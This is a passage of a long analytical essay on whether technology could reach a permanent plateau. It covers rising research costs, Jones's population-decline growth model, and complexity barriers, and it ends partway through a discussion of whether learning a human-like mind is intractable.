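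Partial results are more informative than elapsed time. Fusion researchers could watch the triple product rise for thirty years before any machine released more energy than it took in, whereas someone guessing the digits of the random lock sees no sign of progress before success. The causes of failure are also informative. If engineers keep removing one cause and meeting a different one, the chance of success is probably rising. If the same fault returns in every design, the chance may be falling with each attempt, perhaps fast enough for the chances to have a finite sum.

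Proving that a step will never happen takes an explanation of why it can't, because a run of failures, however long, doesn't rule out a later success. The Paris Academy of Sciences stopped examining proposals for perpetual motion machines in 1775, after generations of inventors had failed to build one. Physicists could not show that all future attempts would fail until they established the law of conservation of energy in the 1840s.

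## When each advance costs more than the last

The delay argument assumes that people will have the resources for each step when they reach it. They may eventually run short if every advance makes the next one require more. Bostrom describes such a pattern when he asks how quickly machine intelligence could improve. He notes that people make the easiest improvements first, so each later one takes more intelligence and labour. He does not consider whether this pattern could cause a plateau.

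Rising costs alone do not permanently halt progress. A civilisation with a fixed annual research budget can pay for a step that costs a thousand times that amount by spending on it for a thousand years. This fails if the budget keeps shrinking, or if the first equipment bought wears out before the last arrives. If equipment loses 2 per cent of its value each year, the stock stops growing at fifty years' worth of spending, because the annual loss then equals the annual budget. An experiment that needed sixty years' worth of equipment at once would be permanently out of reach.

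### How much more effort research now takes

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity by dividing a technology's annual percentage improvement by the number of effective researchers. They calculated that number by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, so it reflects spending on laboratory instruments as well as staff.

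Computer chips are a well-known example. Sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over about 21 doublings, each required an average of about 15 per cent more researchers than the one before.

For the American economy as a whole, they measured the output of research by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while this growth has slowed. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of about 41, or roughly 5 per cent a year. They also found that research productivity had declined for crop yields and medicine. According to the blog Nintil, Boeing and Hünermund later applied the same method outside the United States and also found a decline.

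The aggregate figure is the least secure of these results. Guzey, a critic of the study, argues that total factor productivity is a bad measure of innovation. It falls in recessions, for example, when factories stand idle even though people still know how to run them. The objection does not apply to the result for chips, where researchers can measure progress by counting components.

Research productivity also measures advances in percentages, so going from a thousand components to two thousand counts as much as going from a billion to two billion, although the second adds a million times as many. Percentages are the right measure for judging whether exponential growth will continue. But a plateau depends on whether people can reach a fixed threshold, and some of the posthuman thresholds are only a few doublings away. Raising life expectancy to 500 years would take fewer than three doublings.

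Research effort can't keep growing at its past rate for long if only people do research. The world has roughly ten million researchers and about 3.6 billion workers. If the number of researchers kept growing by 4.3 per cent a year, the American average since the 1930s, every worker would be a researcher in about 140 years. Progress will probably slow well before then, but it could keep slowing indefinitely without stopping.

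### Rescher's arms race against nature

The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher made a similar argument about science in *Scientific Progress* (1978). He compared research to prospecting. Scientists first make the discoveries that their existing instruments allow. When those discoveries run out, they need hotter furnaces, stronger magnets or more energetic particles to find anything new. Rescher described science as an arms race against nature because each new level of equipment costs much more than the last.

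He proposed that the number of first-rate discoveries grows with the logarithm of total effort, so scientists must increase their cumulative effort tenfold to make each new batch of the same size. On a constant budget, they would make as many first-rate discoveries between year 100 and year 1,000 as between year 10 and year 100, and the next batch would take until year 10,000. They would make only seven such batches between year 100 and year one billion.

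Rescher concluded that science would slow down but never end. A logarithm has no upper limit, so if discoveries accumulate logarithmically, as he claimed, scientists on a constant budget would eventually make any given number of them. His law therefore predicts a delay, which might last longer than the Earth.

### What happens if the number of researchers keeps falling

Slowing progress stops altogether if research effort shrinks fast enough. Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, derived this result in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) by assuming permanent population decline in standard models of economic growth. In the 2019 United Nations figures he used, women were having an average of 1.8 children in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.4 in Japan, whereas a stable population needs slightly more than two. China's rate has since dropped to about one.

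Let *A* be the level of knowledge and *N* the number of people doing research. In Jones's simplest model everyone has ideas while they work, so *N* is the whole population. Knowledge grows at the proportional rate

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *a* *N*<sup>λ</sup> *A*<sup>−β</sup>

where *a* is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly proportional improvements get harder as knowledge grows. If β is 3, doubling the level of knowledge means that people need eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate.

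Now let the population fall steadily at the rate η, so that *N* = *N*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−η*t*</sup>. Multiplying both sides of the first equation by *A*<sup>β</sup> leaves only the population on the right:

*A*<sup>β−1</sup> d*A*/d*t* = *a* *N*<sub>0</sub><sup>λ</sup> e<sup>−λη*t*</sup>

The left side is the rate of change of *A*<sup>β</sup>/β. Adding up both sides from the present to time *t*, and writing *g* for the growth rate of knowledge at the start, gives

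*A*/*A*<sub>0</sub> = [1 + (β*g*/λη)(1 − e<sup>−λη*t*</sup>)]<sup>1/β</sup>

As time passes, the last exponential shrinks to nothing, and knowledge approaches a ceiling:

*A*<sub>final</sub>/*A*<sub>0</sub> = (1 + β*g*/λη)<sup>1/β</sup>

Jones takes his exponents from the earlier study. With β = 3 and λ = 1, and with both *g* and η at 1 per cent a year, knowledge never exceeds its present level multiplied by the cube root of 4, a gain of about 59 per cent. With β = 2 and λ = 3/4, the other pair he considers, the maximum gain is about 91 per cent. Income per person rises by the same proportion.

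Progress would fade within a few generations. Knowledge would get halfway to its ceiling in 49 years with the first pair of exponents and 73 years with the second. Jones gives 85 to 133 years, but those figures match his formula for a population that falls by 0.5 per cent a year, not 1 per cent.

No law forbids any step in this model, and no step is too complex to divide. People make some progress every year for ever, but the gains shrink so quickly that their total is limited, because a workforce shrinking by 1 per cent a year will only ever do as much research as today's workforce could do in 100 years. Even if ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0), there is still a ceiling, though it rises to 2.7 times the present level of knowledge.

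In the model, *A*<sup>β</sup> grows each year by an amount proportional to *N*<sup>λ</sup>. Whatever path the population takes, knowledge therefore has a ceiling only if the sum of *N*<sup>λ</sup> over all future years is finite. A constant population, however small, never meets that condition, and neither does a temporary decline.

Knowledge can also level off under a constant population if people keep losing some of it. Jones leaves such losses out of his model, though he remarks that with them, living standards would fall as the population shrank. He mentions the economist Michael Kremer's observation that Tasmania's small, isolated population lost technology over thousands of years. Kremer thought such losses were probably unimportant for the world as a whole. But suppose that research adds 1 per cent to knowledge this year and that people lose 0.1 per cent of it every year. With β =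 3, research adds only 0.1 per cent a year once knowledge reaches 2.2 times its present level, which is just enough to replace what people lose.

The table shows how much depends on these assumptions. It uses β = 3 and λ = 1, with research adding 1 per cent to knowledge in the first year.

| Researchers | Ceiling on knowledge (present level = 1) | Time to reach ten times the present level |
|---|---|---|
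| Constant number | none | 33,000 years |
| Falling by 1% a year for 200 years, then constant | none | 246,000 years |
| Falling by 0.5% a year for ever | 1.9 | never |
| Falling by 1% a year for ever | 1.6 | never |
| Constant number, with 0.1% of knowledge lost each year | 2.2 | never |

The plateaus in the last three rows could last for different lengths of time. A population of eight billion that falls by 1 per cent a year drops below 100 people in about 1,800 years. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, and it is as much extinction as stagnation. If the survivors stabilised their numbers, knowledge would grow again, very slowly and without a ceiling. Permanent population decline therefore cannot keep a civilisation on a plateau for a million years, but a steady loss of knowledge could, because it does not require the population to change.

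It is unclear how these ceilings relate to a posthuman condition, because *A* is an average over the whole economy and nobody knows what value of it would go with a life expectancy of 500 years. This average also hides large differences between technologies. Bloom's figures for chips imply a β of only about 0.2. With growth of 35 per cent a year, the same formula would let chips improve about 30,000-fold before a population shrinking by 1 per cent a year brought progress to a halt, if physics allowed it. A civilisation whose economy had nearly stopped growing could still advance quickly in a field where improvements get harder only slowly.

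### Gelis-Filho's universal limit

Antonio Gelis-Filho, a public policy researcher at Brazil's Getúlio Vargas Foundation, argues for a plateau without assuming that the population falls. In *Is there a universal limit to technological development?*, he proposes that every technological civilisation reaches a limit not far above humanity's present level. His main aim is to explain why astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations, but the four causes he lists are economic and would apply whether or not aliens exist.

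The first is that social complexity brings diminishing returns. Gelis-Filho takes the idea from the archaeologist Joseph Tainter, who set it out in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems such as feeding a larger population by adding officials, roads, armies and specialised trades. The early additions bring large benefits, but later ones cost more and achieve less. Eventually a society spends so much on maintaining itself that it has little left for emergencies. Drought, war or disease may then destroy it, but Tainter regards the diminishing returns as the underlying cause.

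Bostrom makes two objections to using this idea to explain a plateau. One is that Tainter's theory explains collapse, so it would need modification to explain stagnation. The modification does not seem hard to supply, since a prudent society could stop adding complexity once adding more was no longer worth the resources, and then stay at that level. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, consider a similar choice. They start from evidence that the energy use of cities rises faster than their populations, so that a growing society needs innovations at ever shorter intervals to avoid collapse. A society that saw the danger could choose stability over growth, but it might still improve its technology if it used the improvements to do more with the same energy.

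Bostrom's other, stronger objection is that it is unclear whether the technologies for a posthuman condition would require much more complex social organisation than exists today. Some technologies do depend on complex organisation. The machines that print the most advanced chips, for example, have more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries. But inventions can also make life simpler. A rooftop solar panel supplies power without a mine, a railway or a boiler crew. Diminishing returns on today's institutions would explain a plateau only if people could find no simpler way to organise the same work, and neither Tainter's history nor Gelis-Filho's argument establishes that they couldn't.

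The second cause is that maintaining existing technology takes more and more labour. If upkeep takes 20 per cent of the labour available for technology today and grows in proportion to the amount of technology, it will take all of that labour once there is five times as much technology, leaving none to develop anything new. But upkeep may not grow in proportion. ENIAC, an American electronic computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 valves, and one failed every day or two. A modern phone has billions of transistors and usually works for years without repair. People also reduce upkeep by abandoning technology they no longer need, as they did with most of the telegraph network.

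The third cause is that scientific theories will become too expensive to test. *Why haven't we found intelligent alien civilizations?*, Conor Feehly's interview with Gelis-Filho for Space.com, mentions the Large Hadron Collider, which cost $4.75 billion to build, and the International Space Station, which costs $3 billion a year. ITER, the fusion project, will cost an estimated $18 to $20 billion. Gelis-Filho expects civilisations to reach an "uncrossable gap", where the next useful experiment needs far more energy than their technology can provide.

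Present costs are far below what humanity could pay. Building ITER will cost less than 0.02 per cent of one year's world output. The world spends around 2 per cent of its output on research each year. If all of that went into equipment that lost 2 per cent of its value annually, the equipment could accumulate to about 5,000 times the cost of ITER.

The energy gap may be real, though. Physicists expect gravity and quantum mechanics to become inseparable at about 10<sup>15</sup> times the collision energy of the Large Hadron Collider. With magnets of the same strength, a collider for that energy would need a ring about 2,500 light years around, even ignoring the energy its particles would radiate away, and no budget could ever pay for it.

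However, physicists can sometimes test a theory without reproducing the energies it describes. In the simplest theory uniting three of the four fundamental forces, those forces merge at energies tens of billions of times higher than any accelerator has reached. But the theory also predicts that protons decay, and a large tank of water contains so many protons that some should decay within a few years. In the 1980s physicists ruled out the theory by watching such tanks for signs of decay.

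The last cause is catastrophes that damage civilisation without ending it. In the model with losses, destroying a tenth of all knowledge once a century has about the same average effect as losing 0.1 per cent a year, which gives a ceiling at about 2.2 times the present level. To hold technology down permanently, such catastrophes would have to recur for as long as civilisation survived, and people would have to keep losing knowledge they could have copied and stored elsewhere. Bostrom's objection to recurrent collapse also applies here, because one recovery that made later disasters less damaging would end the cycle.

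Gelis-Filho puts the limit near the present level of technology by assuming that humanity is typical of technological civilisations. This is the least convincing part of the hypothesis, because an economist in 1900 could have made the same assumption and concluded that technology would stop not far beyond the steam engine.

### Whether a posthuman condition needs new physics

Even if Gelis-Filho is right that nobody will ever test a theory that goes beyond relativity and quantum mechanics, technology would soon stop only if further advances depended on such a theory. He observes that science changed far more between 1830 and 1930 than it has since, and that the physics of recent decades has had much less effect on technology. The second observation arguably counts against him, because since 1930 people have invented the transistor, the laser and gene editing, and discovered the structure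 of DNA, all without a deeper theory of matter than physicists already had.

The posthuman criteria support the same conclusion, because they involve only ordinary matter at ordinary temperatures. Biologists trying to slow ageing still have an enormous amount to discover, but a larger particle collider would not help them.

Gelis-Filho is also talking about a different threshold. In the interview, he says his limit prevents a civilisation from spreading beyond its own solar system in an organised and self-sustaining way. It would still allow a trillion people to live around the Sun, or a smaller number with a life expectancy of 600 years. He is more pessimistic in his abstract, where he concludes that technology cannot provide humanity with another home. Even if that is correct, people might still pass most of the posthuman thresholds on Earth.

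The study by Bloom and colleagues is more worrying for the delay argument because it concerns applied research. Advances in crop breeding and medicine now take more research effort than they used to, although neither field depends on new fundamental physics. It remains uncertain whether people will keep supplying that effort.

### Whether the population would shrink for ever

Jones presents permanent decline as a possibility that economists had neglected, not as a forecast, and gives several reasons why it might not happen.

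Groups with high birth rates may eventually outnumber the rest. Jones cites a study of ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. If 1 per cent of the world's population belonged to groups growing by 2 per cent a year, while everyone else declined by 1 per cent a year, the growing groups would become the majority in about 150 years. A permanent global decline therefore requires every such group to shrink too, or to lose most of its children to the surrounding culture. Bostrom makes a similar point about a decision to stop research, which would have to bind everyone. However, the number of researchers could fall while the population grew, if the growing groups had little interest in science.

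People might also stop dying of old age. Jones notes that if mortality fell close enough to zero, the population could grow even with very few births. Such low mortality would itself bring about a posthuman condition, and a civilisation would have to achieve it before its research faded.

Governments might try to raise the birth rate, but Jones finds that they could act too late. He calculates the birth rate that would be best for society, counting the ideas that additional people would have. If society adopts this rate early enough, population and knowledge both grow without limit. After a long decline, there is so much knowledge per person that one more person's ideas would make almost no proportional difference. In some versions of the model, even the best policy then lets the population dwindle. Whether this happens depends on how much society values having more people for their own sake.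 A government that wanted only to avoid extinction would still have reason to stop the decline.

### Machines as researchers

Jones also suggests that artificial intelligence could keep living standards rising while the population declines. In his equation, *N* would then stand for the total amount of research done by people and machines. This total would only have to stop shrinking to prevent a plateau, so the number of machines would not have to keep growing forever.

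Machines that took over only part of the work would not speed up research very much. If they did a quarter of it instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about a third faster. Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling at a rate that would cancel this gain in about six years. The speed-up grows steeply as the machines' share approaches 100 per cent, but some work is hard to speed up, such as an experiment on human ageing, which takes years however quickly a machine can plan it.

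Machine researchers may become harder to improve. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect economic growth, includes ceilings on progress in hardware and software. Many standard algorithms already run as fast as is mathematically possible. Such ceilings might prevent research from accelerating forever, but they would not reduce the amount of research. A fixed number of machines working at a fixed speed would be enough to remove the ceiling on knowledge in Jones's model.

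Machines could remove the ceiling on knowledge only if they could run, repair and replace one another as the number of people supervising them fell. If each machine needed a fixed amount of human help, machines would raise the ceiling but not remove it. Suppose that one person can supervise at most 100 machines and that each machine does as much research as a person. Research effort jumps to 101 times its former level and then declines with the population as before. With β = 3 and a population falling by 1 per cent a year, the ceiling rises from 1.6 to 6.7 times the present level of knowledge.

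## Difficulty that cannot be divided into steps

Rising costs slow research, but each advance still leaves people better placed to attempt the next. Bostrom grants that difficulty could still stop progress permanently if every way of reaching a posthuman condition required an enormously complex system that tolerates almost no errors. The system would also have to be one that nobody could create by trial and error or assemble from separately tested parts.

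Bostrom mentions three arguments that complexity barriers exist, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, and Lyle Burkhead, a critic of molecular nanotechnology. He calls all three "problematic" but doesn't say why.

### Why separate parts matter

In 1962 the American social scientist Herbert Simon told a story about two watchmakers that shows how much separate parts help. Each makes watches with 1,000 parts, and each has to stop whenever a customer telephones, at which point the piece in his hands falls apart. One watchmaker puts all 1,000 parts together in a single run. The other makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a call each time a watchmaker adds a part, the man without units needs an average of

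(0.99<sup>−1000</sup> − 1)/0.01 ≈ 2.3 million

additions to finish one watch. His rival needs about 10.6 additions for each unit and has 111 units to make, so he finishes after about 1,170.

The gap between the two men widens quickly as the device gets larger. For a device with 10,000 parts, the man who uses units needs about 11,700 additions. The man who does not needs more than 10<sup>45</sup>, which would take about 10<sup>38</sup> years at one addition a second. In the model of a long delay, a complexity barrier is therefore a single step that may be possible but has an average wait far longer than any civilisation will last.

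Trial and error can shorten the wait if failures show people what to change. It does not help when every failure looks alike, as with the random lock, or when a failure kills everyone who might have learned from it. (The second case would end in extinction rather than a plateau.)

Engineers can also work out in advance that a design will succeed, a method Bostrom's description omits. NASA's engineers counted 344 points at which a single failure could have crippled the James Webb Space Telescope, and nobody could have gone out to repair it. If each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance of all of them working would be only 71 per cent. The telescope unfolded successfully in January 2022, after years of testing its parts and simulating the whole. Software engineers can sometimes go further and prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. In 2009 a team in Australia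 did this for the roughly 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took about 20 person-years, so the method is laborious, but a difficulty would be a real complexity barrier only if neither calculation nor experiment could overcome it.

### A machine with a million parts

Suppose a machine has a million parts, each with a 99.999 per cent chance of working, and any single failure stops the machine. It will work only about once in 22,000 tries, like the self-assembled product with ten million joins.

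If engineers cannot make the parts more reliable, they can install three copies of each, with a device that takes a majority vote. A set of three then fails only if at least two copies fail. With *p* as the chance that one copy fails, the chance of this is

3*p*<sup>2</sup> − 2*p*<sup>3</sup>

If *p* = 10<sup>−5</sup>, each set fails with a probability of about 3 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, so a machine with a million sets works 99.97 per cent of the time. Engineers can therefore build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by using three times as many.

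The calculation assumes that the voters never fail. If each of the million voters failed as often as an ordinary part, the machine would again work only about once in 22,000 tries. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed that duplicating the voters too solves most of this problem. His method works if every component's error rate is below a threshold, though a fault in the last component before the output can still spoil the result.

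The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which is harder to arrange. Three identical pumps may all fail because of one flood or one design mistake. The table shows what happens if such a common cause accounts for part of each component's chance of failing.

| Share of failures that disable all three copies | Chance that the machine works |
|---|---|
| None | 99.97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% |
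| 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 37% |
| All | 1 in 22,000 |

Safety engineers commonly assume that between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 failures of duplicated equipment have a common cause. Even at 1 in 10, more than a third of the machines would work, and engineers would learn from the rest which common causes to remove.

### Perrow on accidents

Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that safety devices can themselves produce new failures. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped to bring about the meltdown. Perrow distinguishes systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance spreads before operators can respond. He concludes that systems with both properties will have accidents whatever precautions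 people take.

A rough calculation shows how redundancy could make a machine much less reliable overall. A million parts form about 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> pairs. If each pair had one chance in 10<sup>12</sup> of interacting disastrously, the machine would avoid all such interactions 61 per cent of the time. Using three copies of each part would protect against broken parts, but three million parts form nine times as many pairs, and the chance of avoiding a disastrous interaction would fall to about 1 per cent.

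This assumes that any part can affect any other, but engineers can often prevent that. Suppose they divide the tripled machine into 1,000 modules of 3,000 parts, and each module can affect the others only through a single connection. The number of pairs that can interact falls from 4.5 trillion to 4.5 billion, and the chance of escape rises to 99.6 per cent.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, make this reply without the arithmetic. They accept much of what Perrow says about redundancy but object that he considers no other way of making a system safer. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material, remove unnecessary complexity, or loosen the coupling between parts. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. They say designers choose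 tight coupling because it often gives better performance, but a simpler design can usually achieve the same basic goals.

One of the examples that Dulac and colleagues give also suggests that people can learn from these accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues say the accident disabled the reactor permanently, but its operators found the cause, repaired the reactor and ran it again from 1970 to 1972.

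Bostrom illustrates Perrow's argument with security guards, any of whom an attacker might recruit. If each guard has one chance in a thousand of turning traitor, a site with 100 guards has a 10 per cent chance of employing at least one traitor, and doubling the force raises this to 18 per cent. The example comes from the political scientist Scott Sagan, who also suggested that guards may do less when they expect others to act, and that managers may take more risks when they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including the one in which an added guard causes the whole system to fail. But Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that such arguments show only that managers must think carefully about the number of guards, and that more guards could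 still bring a substantial benefit.

Perrow argues that some systems will inevitably have accidents and that society should give up the most dangerous ones. Even if he is right, this would not explain a plateau, because it implies that people can build and run such systems. The Space Shuttle had a little over 4,000 components whose failure could have destroyed it or removed a safeguard against its loss, and it flew with waivers for unresolved problems on more than 3,000 of them. It was lost on two of its 135 missions. That is a terrible record for a passenger vehicle, but a medical treatment that worked 98 per cent of the time could still transform human life.

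### Lanier on software

Software seems closer to Bostrom's description, because one wrong character among millions can stop a program from running. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, complained that programs had hardly improved while computers became exponentially faster. He blamed brittleness, writing that software "breaks before it bends". As a program grows, old code that nobody dares to change comes to dominate it, and programmers spend more of their time making code written at different times work together.

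He also argued that faster hardware alone cannot overcome these problems, because the work a program has to do often grows faster than the amount of data. His laptop in 1990 took about an hour to index its files, while the much faster one he had in 2000 took all night.

In *The Gory Antigora* (2006), an essay for Cato Unbound, he came closer to claiming that trial and error fails. He wrote that small changes to software too often cause crashes, which teach observers nothing and cannot support smooth adaptation. If every change were like that, a programmer would be like someone guessing the digits of the lock.

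But with most changes to software, a programmer can test one function separately, undo a change that breaks something, and repeat a failure as often as necessary to find its cause. Lanier treated the revival of Unix in the form of Linux, a freely available operating system, as a sign of how little the field had progressed. The core of Linux then had around three million lines of code. By 2025, thousands of programmers had built it up through small changes to about 40 million lines, and it ran on most of the world's smartphones and all 500 of the fastest supercomputers. Software at an absolute complexity barrier could not have grown more than tenfold and kept working, though some of the growth may be the bloat Lanier disliked.

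The effect of growing overheads depends on how fast they grow. If doubling the size of a problem quadruples the work, a computer a million times faster can handle a problem 1,000 times as large. Progress is then slower than the improvement in hardware, but it continues. But if adding one item doubles the work, the same computer can handle only 20 more items. Some important problems may grow this way, and Lanier is right that no foreseeable improvement in hardware would solve the largest cases exactly. Programmers often accept an approximate answer instead.

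Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy because of human error or because of its nature, and did not claim to know. As some support for the second possibility, he observed that in every system we know, the layers that can change quickly cannot change much. Germs soon adapt to a new drug, he wrote, but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Since owls do descend from single-celled organisms, the example is better evidence that large changes are slow than that they are impossible. Lanier may not have thought the difficulty was permanent, since he described in *Jaron's World*, his column for Discover, his hope for a "less dismal way" of thinking about software and complexity.

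### Burkhead on molecular manufacturing

In an online discussion in April 1999, Burkhead (1999, *RE: Geniebusters*) argued that a machine able to make anything, including copies of itself, would have to be as complex as an industrial economy. Drexler's supporters had imagined a self-contained factory that would make whatever its owner asked for. Burkhead asked where the factory's sealed chamber would come from, and then who would make the machines that made the chamber. He concluded that nobody could do without "the whole ecology of factories". He added that the difficulty of a design depends on the complexity of the task, not the size of the parts.

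Brown (1999), in an earlier message with the same title, compared a general-purpose molecular fabricator to one automated factory. The fabricator would use the same process for many different products, which would remove most of the complexity of running thousands of specialised plants. He estimated that the system needed to make "anything" would shrink from the size of a large nation to that of a small one, or perhaps a large city.

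Others questioned the link between complexity and difficulty. Sunley (1998) pointed out in the same debate that engineers assemble computers from components they already trust. He had paid about $900 for a 450-megahertz computer, less than half what his father had paid for a 20-megahertz one in the late 1980s. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reject the assumption that a machine must be as complex as a living cell to copy itself. They propose moving functions out of the device wherever possible. For example, a large external computer could send the device simple commands so it would not have to carry its own instructions.

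These replies weaken the argument that the size of the task is a barrier to building an assembler, but they do not show that anyone can build one, since the chemistry that Smalley questioned remains untested. Mark Gubrud, commenting on the Foresight Institute's website, complained that Burkhead never calculated a number or found a fault in Drexler's calculations.

Burkhead disputed the idea of a sudden breakthrough in which intelligent machines would do all the design work for free, but he did not argue that molecular manufacturing would never arrive. He held that any machine able to do such work would have to be paid or otherwise motivated. Without free labour, he wrote, nanotechnology would emerge from existing technology over decades, "step by laborious step". Bostrom regards this kind of difficulty as a delay.

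His comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. An industrial economy makes almost everything people ask for, including the parts of new factories. No one designed it as a whole, and people built it up over centuries from workshops and firms that were useful from the start. If a molecular factory has to be as complex as an industrial economy, the existing economy is evidence that people can create such systems.

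### Quantum error correction as a test

Quantum computers provide a better test, because some scientists have argued that noise would make them unworkable in principle, and laboratories can now check this claim. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of the states 0 and 1. Almost any disturbance can spoil these combinations. Engineers cannot protect a qubit by making three copies and taking a majority vote, because quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown state and measuring the state would disturb it.

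A quantum computer can spread one logical qubit across many physical ones. Repeated measurements check whether groups of neighbouring qubits are consistent, without revealing the stored information, and a classical computer infers from the mismatches where errors occurred. In the late 1990s several groups of theorists proved the threshold theorem, which says that this method can make the logical error rate as low as desired, provided that the physical error rate is below a fixed threshold and errors are not too strongly correlated.

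For the widely used surface code, the logical error rate per cycle of checks is roughly proportional to

(*p*/*p*<sub>th</sub>)<sup>(*d*+1)/2</sup>

Here *p* is the physical error rate, *p*<sub>th</sub> is the threshold, and *d* is the code distance, a measure of the code's size. A code of distance *d* uses 2*d*<sup>2</sup> − 1 physical qubits. Raising the distance by two halves the logical error rate if *p* is half the threshold, but doubles it if *p* is twice the threshold, because the additional qubits then introduce more errors than the checks can remove.

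Gil Kalai, an Israeli mathematician, has argued for many years that real devices will not meet these conditions. He conjectured that errors in highly entangled qubits would be strongly correlated, so that many qubits would fail together. He also argued that the effort needed to keep errors low would grow exponentially with the number of qubits. This is in effect Perrow's argument applied to physics, since error correction would itself create the conditions that make it fail.

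The first results were inconclusive. In 2023 a Google team reported that a code of distance 5 had an error rate of 2.91 per cent per cycle, barely below the 3.03 per cent for distance 3. In December 2024 the company published results from a new chip on which each increase of two in distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. A logical qubit of distance 7, made from 101 physical qubits, had an error rate of 0.143 per cent and kept its information 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

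Two other groups have since obtained similar results. In December 2025, Chinese researchers reported reducing errors by a factor of 1.4, also with a superconducting chip and a code of distance 7. In a paper published in *Nature* in January 2026, a Harvard-led team used up to 448 atoms held in place by lasers and found that the larger of two codes reduced errors by a factor of 2.14.

If Google's factor held for larger codes, an error rate of one in a million would require a distance-27 code, which uses 1,457 physical qubits for each logical one. An error rate of one in a trillion would require about 8,000 physical qubits for each logical one. Both numbers are large, but reducing the error rate a millionfold would take only five to six times as many qubits, far less than the exponential growth that Kalai predicted.

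Correlated errors did appear, however, when the Google team ran a simpler code that corrects only one of the two types of quantum error, which let them look for much rarer failures. On an earlier chip, the error rate had stopped falling at around one in a million, because high-energy particles disturbed large areas. After engineers redesigned the chip, the error rate fell exponentially with the size of the code until it reached about 10<sup>−10</sup> per cycle, a floor about 10,000 times lower. It stopped there because bursts of errors, which had a different cause, struck many qubits at once about once an hour. One would expect this pattern from a series of feasible steps, although the next floor may be harder to lower.

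Kalai has urged caution about Google's claims and suggested that they may reflect methodological errors. Three groups agree on error correction, which makes that explanation less likely there, but the dispute is not quite over. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google estimated that breaking a common form of encryption would take just under a million physical qubits, and a new kind of correlation could appear between a hundred qubits and a million. Still, the experiments have contradicted the prediction that larger codes would perform worse.

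### Whether every design has working intermediates

Evolution has produced systems far more complex than anything people have built. It did so without planning or testing parts separately, which was possible because the intermediate forms worked. In 1994 the biologists Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger modelled how a flat patch of light-sensitive tissue could develop into an eye with a lens. They divided the change into 1,829 steps of 1 per cent, each of which sharpened the image. They calculated that even with weak selection, the whole sequence would take fewer than 400,000 generations. The model covers only part of the problem, because it starts with tissue that already responds to light and leaves out the brain.

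In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues used self-copying computer programs to test how much intermediate steps matter. Programs received extra processing time when random changes enabled them to perform logical operations. The most complex operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when they were not.

Some useful designs may have no such intermediates. Lanier asks how evolution could have produced marvellous feet and fins but missed the wheel. Bacteria swim by turning filaments with rotating motors, but no animal has wheels to travel on. A wheel has to turn freely on its axle, so blood vessels and nerves could not cross the joint without twisting, and a partly detached limb would be a handicap. Wheels are also of little use without fairly smooth ground.

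People could make wheels because a carpenter can keep working on a cart that is useless until it is finished. Similarly, a stone arch falls down if a single stone is missing, so builders lay the stones on a wooden frame and remove it once the arch can support itself. Engineers can therefore reach some designs that natural selection cannot, provided they can predict how the finished product will behave.

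Another way to build small, precise machines is to use tools to make smaller tools. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* describes the physicist Richard Feynman's suggestion that a pair of remote-controlled hands could make a pair one quarter the size, which could then make a still smaller pair. Fourteen rounds would shrink a 10-centimetre hand to less than a nanometre. Each pair would be a working machine that engineers could test before making the next. But surfaces stick together more strongly at small sizes, and each pair has to be accurate enough to make a better one. A hand less than a nanometre across would also contain hardly any atoms from which to form fingers.

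A complexity barrier therefore requires a design for which no partial version works, no scaffold helps and no calculation can predict the result. Nobody has identified such a design for an important technology, but one would be hard to recognise if it existed. Evolution's record can't rule one out either, because biologists see only the complex organisms that evolved and not those that failed to evolve for lack of suitable intermediates.

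### Whether learning a human-like mind is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that producing human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning that the resources required grow too fast for anyone to do it except in trivially small cases. They accept that human-like AI may be possible in principle.

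Their proof concerns an idealised engineer who can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation with the behaviours a person might show in it. She must find a program, within a set length limit, that chooses a suitable behaviour noticeably more often than random guessing would. This standard is very low, so a proof that even meeting it is intractable would seem to settle the matter.

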